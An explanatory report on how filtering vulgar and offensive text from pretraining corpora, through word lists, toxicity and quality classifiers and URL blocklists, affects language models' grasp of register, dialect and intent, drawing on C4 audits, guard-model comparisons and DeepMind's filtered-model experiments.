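# How removing vulgar and offensive text from training data affects language models' grasp of register and intent

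## Register, intent and the cleaning of training text

Toxicity filtering removes profane, insulting, threatening, hateful or sexually explicit text from a language model's training data, usually to stop the model from writing such text. But people swear at close friends as well as strangers, and they repeat other people's insults in order to complain about them. A model that has read little of this language may have trouble telling these uses apart, which it would need to do if a forum used it as a moderator.

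### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. At each point in a very large corpus, mostly web pages, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in roughly the manner of its training text.

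Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. A developer who wants an abuse detector might take a pretrained model and train it on fifty thousand comments, each labeled "abusive" or "not abusive".

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that human raters prefer. Developers teach a chatbot to decline harmful requests mostly at this stage. They usually filter toxic text much earlier, from the pretraining corpus, so post-training builds on what the base model learned from the text that remained.

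### Register and intent

Register is the variety of language suited to a situation, such as legal prose, banter or an argument in the comments under a football video. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition from corpus linguistics, "situationally characterized text varieties", and works with nine main registers of English web text, including narrative, opinion, how-to instructions and "interactive discussion", which mostly means forums. Intent is what a speaker is trying to do with an utterance, and it may differ from the literal meaning.

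Readers can tell how to take the word "bastard" only from the setting, the relationship and the purpose. A driver who shouts "Move, you bastard" at a cyclist is insulting him. A friend who texts "You lucky bastard, congratulations" is being affectionate, and would sound less warm without the word. A court reporter who writes that the defendant "called the victim a bastard" is quoting. "My cat has two moods, asleep and bastard" is a joke. A remark can also be hostile without any slur or swear word, as in "People like you always find their level". Researchers call this implicit abuse.

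Quotation causes trouble even for fairly capable models. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by intent, separating "toxic" pages that promote harm from "topical" pages that only discuss it. They gave GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model from 2024, detailed instructions and tested it on 491 pages labelled by two experts. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector catches most toxic pages and raises few false alarms. The model scored 0.88 on sexual content but only 0.67 on hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower score to pages that merely report someone's hateful statement.

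In most of this research, "toxic" text is text that a classifier or a human annotator marks as profane, insulting, threatening, hateful or sexually explicit. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues say that they have no ground truth and that they count a document as toxic when it triggers an automated classifier. Human readers would not supply a firm standard either, since 85% of comments in the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) drew some disagreement among raters.

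### Four ways to clean a corpus

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. The four that matter most here are word lists, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and lists of blocked web addresses, which can treat the same page very differently.

Suppose a web crawl picks up a thread from a cycling forum. A rider reports that a van driver yelled, "Get off the road, you bastard." A friend replies, "Glad you're in one piece, you daft bastard." A third member adds, "At your age most people can afford a car."

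A blocklist filter removes every document that contains a word on its list. Google's C4 corpus is the best-known product of this method. If "bastard" is on the list, the filter removes the whole thread, including any useful advice about van drivers, whether the word appears in a quoted insult or an affectionate one. The one unkind thing a forum member says to another, the remark about the car, contains no listed word and would have stayed in the corpus on its own. A blocklist also can't distinguish between a word's meanings. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found many instances of "bitch" in a collection of historical newspapers, all referring to female dogs or other animals.

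A toxicity filter scores each document with a classifier trained on labelled examples and removes the documents that score above a threshold. If the cycling thread scores 0.6, the filter removes it at a threshold of 0.5 but keeps it at 0.7. Although a classifier can in principle take context into account, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) point out in *RealToxicityPrompts* that in practice such detectors rely too heavily on swear words and slurs. The friend's reply would therefore probably raise the thread's score, and the sneer about the car would hardly change it.

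Quality filters, by contrast, keep documents that resemble a reference such as Wikipedia or published books, and discard the rest. They are not designed to catch insults, but they may well discard a polite forum thread because it has clipped sentences and missing capitals. They therefore reduce the amount of text in that informal register, whether or not it is offensive.

The fourth method uses a list of blocked web addresses and removes everything from the sites on it, whatever the text says. The thread stays intact unless the cycling forum is listed, in which case every discussion of brake pads is removed too. Arnett and colleagues observe that these lists may work well against pornography but do not directly address the other kinds of offensive text common on the web.

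Developers often combine methods. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, filtered its web pages with a lenient quality classifier and then two toxicity classifiers. Many developers disclose far less about their filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most do not release the scripts needed to reproduce it, so outsiders often cannot tell how much rude text a commercial model was trained on.

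### Perspective scores and thresholds

Much of the research measures toxicity with Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language.

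A toxicity score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would call a comment toxic. About eight readers in ten would call a comment with a score of 0.8 toxic. The score does not measure how bad the comment is, so a mild insult that everybody notices can outscore a vicious remark that half the readers miss. Gehman and colleagues treat a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

To filter a corpus by toxicity score, the developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it, so a lower threshold makes a stricter filter. A threshold of 0.95 removes only text that nearly everyone would call toxic, while 0.3 also removes text that most readers would accept. Longpre and colleagues tried five thresholds between these two values. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents and so leaves a corpus with a higher share of offensive text. Some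 developers fix the amount to remove instead of the score. For *Apertus* (2025), an openly documented multilingual model, the developers used their own classifiers and dropped the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores.

Perspective was trained on online comments, which are much shorter than web pages. Mendu and colleagues cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and took the highest score of any piece, so that one toxic passage could get the whole page flagged. Even so, the service caught only 51% of the pages that their experts had labelled toxic. Part of the shortfall comes from their broad definition, which includes disinformation and guides to fraud. But on a separate set of short texts, confined to sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content, Perspective still caught only 55%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will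 close on December 31, 2026, after which researchers will no longer be able to score new text on the scale that most of the earlier experiments used.

### Two expectations

The worry about filtering rests on the hypothesis that a model trained on very little offensive language cannot learn how its use varies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. A network has to represent more concepts than its internal space has dimensions, so some concepts must share directions. If the corpus contains little toxic text, the representation of toxicity may overlap with that of an unrelated, more common concept, which makes toxicity harder to detect and control. More toxic examples should reduce this overlap. Li and colleagues apply this reasoning only to toxicity as a whole, but it extends naturally to register. If the uses of "bastard" that survive a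 filter are mostly quotations in news reports, the model has few examples from which to learn the word's affectionate use.

Some evidence suggests that the kind of text a model is trained on shapes what it can do. Myntti and colleagues trained small models, of 1.71 billion parameters, each on a single register. The model trained on narrative text did well on questions about social situations and poorly on science questions. Adding forum discussion to a mixture of better-performing registers lowered the average score. The benchmarks covered science, common sense and general knowledge, but did not test understanding of abuse or sarcasm. A developer who chose data by such benchmarks would have a reason to remove forum text without knowing how it affected the model's grasp of tone.

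There are two reasons to expect the opposite, that filtering does little harm to understanding. The first is that filters miss some of the text they target. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1% to 4.1% of the material in large web corpora is toxic by their definition. A filter that catches half of it leaves roughly 1% to 2% of the corpus, or ten to twenty million toxic pages in a crawl of a billion. Topical pages, which discuss harm without promoting it, make up another 3.4% to 10.6%. Even a small amount of remaining text may teach a model a good deal. *DETER* (2026), which tries to suppress medical knowledge in a model, notes that prediction error on a filtered subject drops quickly once even a few documents on it get past the filter. Medicine is an imperfect guide to offensive language, since a model may need only a few mentions to learn a fact, whereas the uses of an insult vary with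 who is speaking and who is listening.

The other supporting argument is that models can learn from labelled examples what pretraining left out. Mendu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on about 250,000 web pages labelled by GPT-4 Omni. Hate-BERT, a model specialized in abusive language, reached an F1 of 0.81 at detecting toxic pages, while two general-purpose models given passages of the same length reached 0.82 and 0.83. Any advantage Hate-BERT had at the start was gone after fine-tuning, which counts against the need for extra exposure to abuse. The result is weaker evidence that a model can do with less exposure than usual, because neither general-purpose model was pretrained on a corpus cleaned of offensive text.

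The disagreement can be tested directly. If labels can make up for missing exposure, models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered text should detect abuse equally well after the same fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues ran that comparison and found that the filtered models did worse, though the size and causes of the gap need a closer look. The answer may also depend on the kind of abuse. A few thousand labels can probably teach a model which words are slurs, but it is much less clear whether they can teach it to recognize contempt in a polite sentence.

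### Recognizing, producing and refusing

Recognizing offensive language, producing it and refusing harmful requests are different behaviors that are easy to confuse. Recognizing it means correctly labelling text as toxic or not, and researchers usually check the model's labels against human ones. To measure a model's tendency to produce it, they give the model the beginning of a text, let it continue, and count how often the continuation is toxic. Refusing means declining a harmful request, and researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies.

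A change in what a model produces is weak evidence of a change in what it can recognize. Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a large set of non-toxic sentence openings and sampled 25 continuations of each. For 48% of the openings, at least one continuation was toxic. When they blocked the model from writing any word on a list of profanities and slurs, the figure fell to 43%. The word ban left the weights unchanged, so it did not affect what the model could recognize. Further training on non-toxic documents brought the figure down to 23%. This training changed the weights and might have made the model better or worse at recognizing abuse, but the rate of toxic output does not measure that.

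Refusal has even less to do with vulgar wording, because it concerns what a person is asking for. "Which garden plants would poison a neighbour's dog without anyone noticing?" is a harmful request with no offensive words, while "How the hell do I unblock this bloody sink?" deserves an answer. Refusal also seems to arise at a different stage of training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed the open model OLMo-3 through training and found that the internal patterns separating moral from neutral content had settled by the end of pretraining. The pattern that governs refusal had only a faint precursor in the base model and formed mainly in post-training. Deleting it cut refusals on the test requests from 25% to zero but changed the model's score on moral judgement by only 0.02.

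*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* similarly reports that training models to accept harmful instructions had minimal effect on their internal representation of harm. Both studies deal with harm and morality, so their findings may not apply to rudeness. Still, they are reason enough not to conclude that a model failed to detect what was wrong with a request just because it complied.

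A model's refusal can look like a failure to recognize toxic text. When Arnett and colleagues tested three chat models as annotators of toxic passages in historical books and newspapers, Claude 3 Haiku was the most likely to decline to give a rating. A benchmark that counts missing answers as wrong would treat these refusals as failures of recognition, even though the model may have declined because it recognized the text as toxic.

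## What word lists and classifiers remove

What a model can learn about offensive language depends first on what filters leave in its pretraining corpus. The best-documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), hundreds of gigabytes of English web text that Google researchers introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) and used to pretrain the T5 family of language models.

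Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published three versions of the data, so outsiders can check what the cleaning did. The first contains the English pages before any cleaning, the second contains the pages after every step except the word list, and the third is the finished corpus. The word list removed the text that appears in the second version but not the third.

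### A list made for a search box

C4's builders started from pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl had collected by April 2019. They dropped lines with fewer than three words or no punctuation mark at the end, and documents with fewer than five sentences. They also removed every document containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock photography company. According to its *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock used the list to filter search suggestions and recommendations. Its staff chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and acknowledged that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures.

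It is reasonable for a word list to keep "sex" out of a search box's suggestions, because a customer who needs pictures for a sex education leaflet can still type the word. But C4's filter used the same list to delete whole web pages, so it would delete a page containing the leaflet's text.

### What C4 lost

Before filtering with the word list, the corpus held 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens (here, roughly words and punctuation marks). Afterwards it held 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that stayed.

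If a single listed word is enough to remove a document, longer documents are more likely to be removed. If a writer uses a listed word about once in 10,000 words, at random points, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of removal, a 5,000-word essay has a 39% chance, and an 80,000-word novel is almost certain to be removed. Chance may not fully explain why long documents are removed, since erotic fiction can also be long. But readers learn the most about the people talking, and so about how to take their swearing, from novels, memoirs and long forum threads.

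Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the list had removed and used an algorithm to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. Sorting by topic can't distinguish a page about abuse from an abusive one, so some of the other 69% may still have been harmful.

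The researchers also measured whether 22 kinds of identity term appeared in removed documents more often than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were more strongly associated with removal than racial and ethnic terms were. In a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" contained nothing offensive or sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled documents mentioning either word were offensive or sexual, however, and the percentages are rough because the sample was small.

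The list removed a much larger share of documents in some dialects than in others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of the documents closest to African American English and 32% of those closest to "Hispanic-aligned" English, but only 6.2% of those closest to "White-aligned" English. Because the model was built for tweets, it may misclassify web pages. It may also associate African American English with some of the listed words, which include a reclaimed slur, and that would inflate the gap.

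After the cleaning, only 0.07% of C4's documents counted as African American English. The 42% removal rate implies a share of about 0.11% before the word list was applied, so the variety would have been a small part of the training data even without the list.

Dodge and colleagues point out that a reclaimed anti-Black slur is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, and that rudeness can be friendly. A model could learn this only from documents that contain such words, but the list removes those documents. Sneers and innuendo without a listed word stay in, so the cleaned corpus still contains plenty of hostility but very little swearing, even the affectionate kind. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web corpora and predict that models trained on the filtered text will do poorly on text by and about minorities, though they did not train models to test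 this prediction.

### Seven filters on the same text

Developers have used many alternatives to word lists. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that the Qwen and OLMo teams used toxicity classifiers, while the GPT-3 and Gopher teams used quality classifiers. Some teams never collected much rude text. Google trained BERT, an early model, on Wikipedia and books, and the organizers of the BLOOM project held events where volunteers listed websites worth including.

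Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters by running them on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 web crawl. In each sample, they found about 128,000 mentions of people with entries in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, and grouped these people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

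Two of the filters were word lists: Shutterstock's and a version of Hatebase, a lexicon of slurs. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective, profanity-check, and the classifier used to clean Dolma, an open corpus. The other two were quality classifiers, one favoring pages that resembled Wikipedia and the other pages that resembled OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The filters removed the following percentages of the mentions.

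| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, threshold 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality, Wikipedia reference | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
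| Quality, OpenWebText reference | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The Shutterstock list removed roughly 2% to 4% of mentions, while the OpenWebText filter removed 33% to 45%. The list's figure understates its effect in C4, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentence containing a listed word, whereas C4's builders removed the whole document.

Most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Pornography probably explains part of the gap, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed.

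The most frequent matches show how crude the word lists are. For the Shutterstock list, the top five were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The sample was made up of sentences that name people, so some of the matches for "dick" were probably about men called Dick. The most frequent matches for Hatebase included "married to" and "slave", a word that any history of the Atlantic slave trade would contain.

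The classifiers also differed in which sentences they flagged as toxic. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, and profanity-check also flagged about 90% of these. The Dolma classifier flagged 2,649, but profanity-check flagged only 36% of those. Two developers could each report removing toxic text with a standard classifier and have removed mostly different sentences.

### Quality filters and informal language

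Quality filters very probably remove a greater quantity of informal text than toxicity filters do, because they remove so much more text overall. If a toxicity filter removes 1% of a corpus, the informal text it removes can't exceed 1% of the corpus. A quality filter that removes 45% of the same corpus removes more informal text than that if over one forty-fifth of what it removes is informal.

C4 provides similar evidence. The steps other than the word list cut the corpus from 1.4 trillion tokens to 198 billion, a loss of 86%. A forum reply such as "lol no" fails both rules for single lines because it has too few words and no full stop, even though these steps were not aimed at rudeness. Dodge and colleagues analyzed only the word list, so the amount of conversation the other rules removed is unknown.

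Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only mentions of people notable enough for Wikidata, so their figures cannot settle the matter. Such mentions are common in news, biographies and celebrity gossip. A thread in which cyclists tease each other about their age would count only if someone mentioned a famous rider. The removed sentences may also have come from spam and shop listings as much as from conversation. A better test would sort pages by register before and after each filter, perhaps with the nine categories that Myntti and colleagues used, and compare how much "interactive discussion" remained.

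Quality filters can remove the most informal text and still keep offensive text. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how many of the sentences flagged by word lists and toxicity classifiers would pass the quality filters. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the flagged ones, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more common in the remaining text. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and either 90.5% (according to the paper's table) or 93.5% (according to its text) of the flagged ones. Quality-filtered training data may therefore contain less casual conversation but still a fair amount of abuse.

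### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who calls a neighbour a bastard uses the word. Someone who complains, "He called me a bastard", mentions it, and so does a dictionary. A word list matches the word in either case.

The distinction between using a word and quoting it helps, but it doesn't cover every harmless case. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), an audit of filters, quotes a reviewer whose favorite characters are "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen". The reviewer uses "dyke" with evident affection. Another writer recalls that a Black woman singing about sex in the early 1970s "went over like a pimp at a day care center". This writer uses "pimp" to joke about how badly the song went down, without calling anyone a pimp. Automated systems flagged both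 sentences, but the human annotators would have kept them.

In a third sentence, the writer jokes that missile attacks can be "a lot of fun" and ends with "LOL, no shit". The swearing is aimed at nobody and mostly sets the tone. To classify all three sentences correctly, a filter would need to detect whether the writer is using the word against someone, and checking for quotation marks would not be enough.

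Filters also make mistakes on text with no rude words. The Dolma classifier flagged a description of how to examine a wart. All four filters in the audit passed a promotional sentence in which "camgirls explore the endless possibilities of interactive pleasure". The annotators marked that sentence for removal because it treats sex workers as objects.

### An audit of filters and guard models

Stranisci and colleagues tested whether the systems that screen text before training agree with those that screen it afterwards. They compared four pretraining filters with three guard models, which label another system's prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. The filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, the Dolma classifier, and HateBERT, a model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guard models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which was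 released with a safety benchmark for language models.

The text came from about 103,000 English web pages. The researchers looked for sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin, either directly or through a named person. At least one filter had flagged 72,659 of the sentences they studied, and they compared these with another 257,210 sentences from the same documents that no filter had flagged.

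Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two systems. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Of the four filters, the Shutterstock list agreed most with the guard models. Its kappa was 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model.

A list made for photo searches matches modern guard models better than two trained classifiers do. Sexual vocabulary is common in sexual text, which guard models also screen for, so even a careful reader applying the guard models' rules would often agree with the list. The match therefore doesn't prove that guard models simply react to words.

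The guard models' classifications also differed from one another. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama Guard and the other two. Llama Guard's categories follow Meta's usage policy and give more weight to privacy and intellectual property.

Stranisci and colleagues then compared the percentage of sentences that each system flagged when the text mentioned cisgender or transgender people.

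| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 |

The Shutterstock list and all three guard models flagged transgender mentions about one and a half to two times as often. Hatebase flagged them less often, which the researchers attributed to its lack of anti-transgender vocabulary.

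These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the Shutterstock list would not necessarily remove 77% of everything written about transgender people. Suppose the filters flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about cisgender people and 60 of 1,000 about transgender people. If the Shutterstock list flags 48 of those 100 and 46 of those 60, its rates would be 48% and 77%, even though it would remove slightly fewer sentences about transgender people.

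The four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, but they should add up to at least 100% if each sentence triggered at least one filter. Either the sample or the thresholds must differ from the description.

Pornography may explain part of the difference, as it probably does for the gender gap in the earlier test of seven filters. The audit did not analyze sexual and non-sexual pages separately. Pornography may also help explain its most extreme result, that the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans. A mostly sexual word list would be very unlikely to flag that many sentences in ordinary writing about Guatemala or Panama.

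To provide a human comparison, two undergraduate linguistics students decided whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, with the option of describing the harm of keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. Their reasons for keeping text included practical information, political viewpoints and first-person testimony.

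Stranisci and colleagues call their annotation a first pass. It is good evidence that filters remove a lot of text that some sensible readers would keep, but it does not show how much of that text they remove across the web, or that they are mistaken nine times out of ten. The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed, so the sample contains an unusual number of hard cases. The annotators agreed on 85% of sentences, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46, because two people who keep nearly everything will often agree by chance. They were also asked what harm a removal might do, which may have made them more reluctant to remove text.

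The filters also missed hostile text. Among the sentences that no filter had flagged, MD-Judge marked 2,948 as unsafe under the heading "representation and toxicity", the kind of harm that Hatebase, HateBERT and the Dolma classifier are supposed to catch. These labels are unconfirmed, and the annotators rejected most of the guard models' labels in the sample they checked. But even if only one in ten is right, about 300 hostile sentences got past every filter, in documents where the filters had flagged something else.

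### What developers disclose

Researchers can run such tests only on filters that developers describe, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found that these descriptions have become vaguer. The reports for ten models in their survey, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mention no method for filtering harmful text. Other reports describe their filtering only in general terms. Google's report on Gemma, for example, refers to "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content".

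Disclosure remains uneven in 2025 and 2026. The Apertus and Common Pile teams explained how they used toxicity classifiers, and the Apertus team also stated the share of documents it dropped. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, is a good example of partial disclosure, although one report can't show what is typical.

Reflection AI reports that it had 47 trillion tokens of general English web text after removing duplicates. Rules based on measurable features of each page, such as its length, reduced this to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier reduced it to 6.7 trillion. Together these two steps discarded 86% of the text.

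Reflection AI's account of offensive material is much shorter. It says it filtered "not safe for work" content but doesn't give a threshold or the amount removed. For each page, it computed signals that include a count of blocked words and a category from a list of blocked web addresses, so the older methods are still in use, at least as measurements.

The company took more care over technical text. It found that widely used quality rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the mathematical, scientific and programming pages it wanted, so it put these into separate pools with their own filters. Conversation had no separate pool, and English forum threads on non-technical subjects went into the general one. The published figures do not include the share of the discarded 86% that was banter, quarrelling or abuse.

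## DeepMind's filtered models and dialect

In the same year that Dodge and colleagues made their prediction about filtered models, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran an early test of it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained one model on C4 and three more on versions of C4 that they had filtered further with Perspective. All four models had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than current chatbots have.

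The three filters removed documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 for toxicity, which made up 15%, 43% and 78% of the corpus. These thresholds are very strict compared with the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for moderating comments. The 0.05 filter removed any document that more than about one reader in twenty would call toxic. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or higher, so for every document that at least half of readers would call toxic, the mildest filter removed about 25 documents and the strictest removed about 130.

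C4's builders had already filtered it with their word list, so all four models learned from text with less swearing than usual. The experiment therefore compares training on a little toxic text with training on even less.

Filtering reduced toxic output. Given toxic openings from Gehman and colleagues' test, the standard model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 87% of the openings, compared with 41% for the most strictly filtered model.

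### What loss measures

To measure how much filtering harmed the models, the researchers used language-modelling loss. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if "You lucky" is followed by "bastard", a model that gave "bastard" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 on that word, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens.

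Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 11 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

A higher loss means that the model predicts the text less well. Some text is harder for any model to predict, so the useful comparison is between two models on the same text. The table gives the loss on C4 documents not used in training, split by Perspective score, and on Wikipedia articles. The last column gives accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from context much earlier in it.

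| Model | C4 kept | Loss, score below 0.1 | Loss, score 0.5 or more | Loss, Wikipedia | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1.4 billion | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| Standard, 417 million | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

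The mildest filter raised the loss on harmless text by only 0.03, but on toxic text by 0.54. The strictest filter raised the loss on toxic text by 0.90, which increases perplexity from about 14 to 34.

The small standard model in the last row was slightly worse than the most strictly filtered model on harmless text but much better on toxic text. General weakness therefore doesn't fully explain the filtered model's trouble with toxic text.

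The strictest filter also hurt general performance. The model trained with it scored lower on LAMBADA than a model less than a third its size. The researchers did not train a model on a random 22% of C4 for comparison, so some of the drop may be due to losing most of the corpus. However, they trained all the models for the same number of steps and saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller corpora.

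Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at the AI company Cohere found similar evidence in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021). A small model trained on text filtered with a word list scored about three percentage points lower on the LAMBADA benchmark than one trained on unfiltered text. The gap barely changed when they excluded test passages containing listed words, so the filtered model was also worse on text without those words.

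### Dialect and identity groups

To test dialect, Welbl and colleagues used tweets sorted by dialect with the same statistical model that Dodge and colleagues had applied to C4. The standard language model already had a loss of 5.53 on African American English and 4.77 on White-aligned English, or perplexities of about 250 and 120. The researchers attributed this gap to the scarcity of African American English in C4. At every threshold, filtering increased the loss more on African American English than on White-aligned English, though the researchers published the increases only in a bar chart, without exact numbers.

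Perspective's scores probably explain much of the difference. The service scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. Some of those tweets may have been ruder, but a filter built on such scores will still remove a larger share of the African American English.

The researchers also tested sentences from Wikipedia about different groups of people. The standard model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, the increase was largest for sentences about Hispanic Americans, followed by Asian Americans, African Americans and European Americans. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss under the standard model, 3.46 against 3.68 for European Americans, and may still have had a lower loss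 under the filtered models. Since Wikipedia's sentences about actresses are seldom vulgar, the filters had presumably removed much polite text about women along with the rude text.

Welbl and colleagues also prove that filtering a model's output can introduce a large bias while barely changing the average loss. Suppose a filter discards all but one in 100 million drafts that mention an actress, so the system almost never writes about actresses. For a 500-token article about an actress, the loss per token rises by at most 0.04 (the natural logarithm of 100 million, divided by the 500 tokens).

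### Familiar wording and a grasp of register

Loss is a good measure of how familiar a model is with a kind of wording, but it only indirectly measures whether the model grasps the register. A model that predicts "bastard" after "You lucky" must have learned something about how friends talk. However, a model can have a high loss on a tweet because it did not predict the spelling "sum" for "some", and still represent the meaning correctly. The average loss combines errors from unfamiliar spelling with errors from misunderstanding the register.

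In a later experiment, described in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on a mixture that included some Reddit text. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Adding only non-toxic Reddit sentences lowered the model's perplexity on harmless Reddit text from 18.8 to 17.2, but the probes became no better at recognizing toxicity.

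In another version, Wang and colleagues included the toxic sentences but penalized the model for predicting the most toxic ones. Its perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.9, compared with 17.4 for a model trained normally on the same sentences. The penalized model's probes still recognized toxicity better. A model can therefore improve at either predicting a forum's wording or recognizing abuse without improving at the other.

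Two of the DeepMind study's tests come closer than loss to measuring understanding. A simple toxicity classifier reached an F1 of 0.78 when trained on the standard model's activations and 0.73 when trained on those of the most strictly filtered model, a modest drop given that filtering had removed 78% of the corpus. Human raters also judged whether each continuation matched its opening in topic and style, for example by continuing a news report as news. The average rating fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. This rating mixes topic with style, and the openings were ordinary web sentences, so it could easily miss a problem with banter or dialect. But it gives no sign that filtering damaged the model's general ability to keep to a style.

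### Human ratings and false alarms

Welbl and colleagues asked 49 raters to judge samples of the models' writing, with at least three ratings for each sample. They tested filtering the training data alongside two other methods, discarding toxic outputs and steering the model as it wrote. All these methods made the output less toxic on average, according to both the raters' judgments and Perspective's scores.

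The agreement did not hold for texts that Perspective scored above 0.75. The more strongly the researchers had detoxified a model, the fewer of these texts the raters considered toxic, until most were false alarms. The most extreme result, from combining all three methods, is based on only three such texts.

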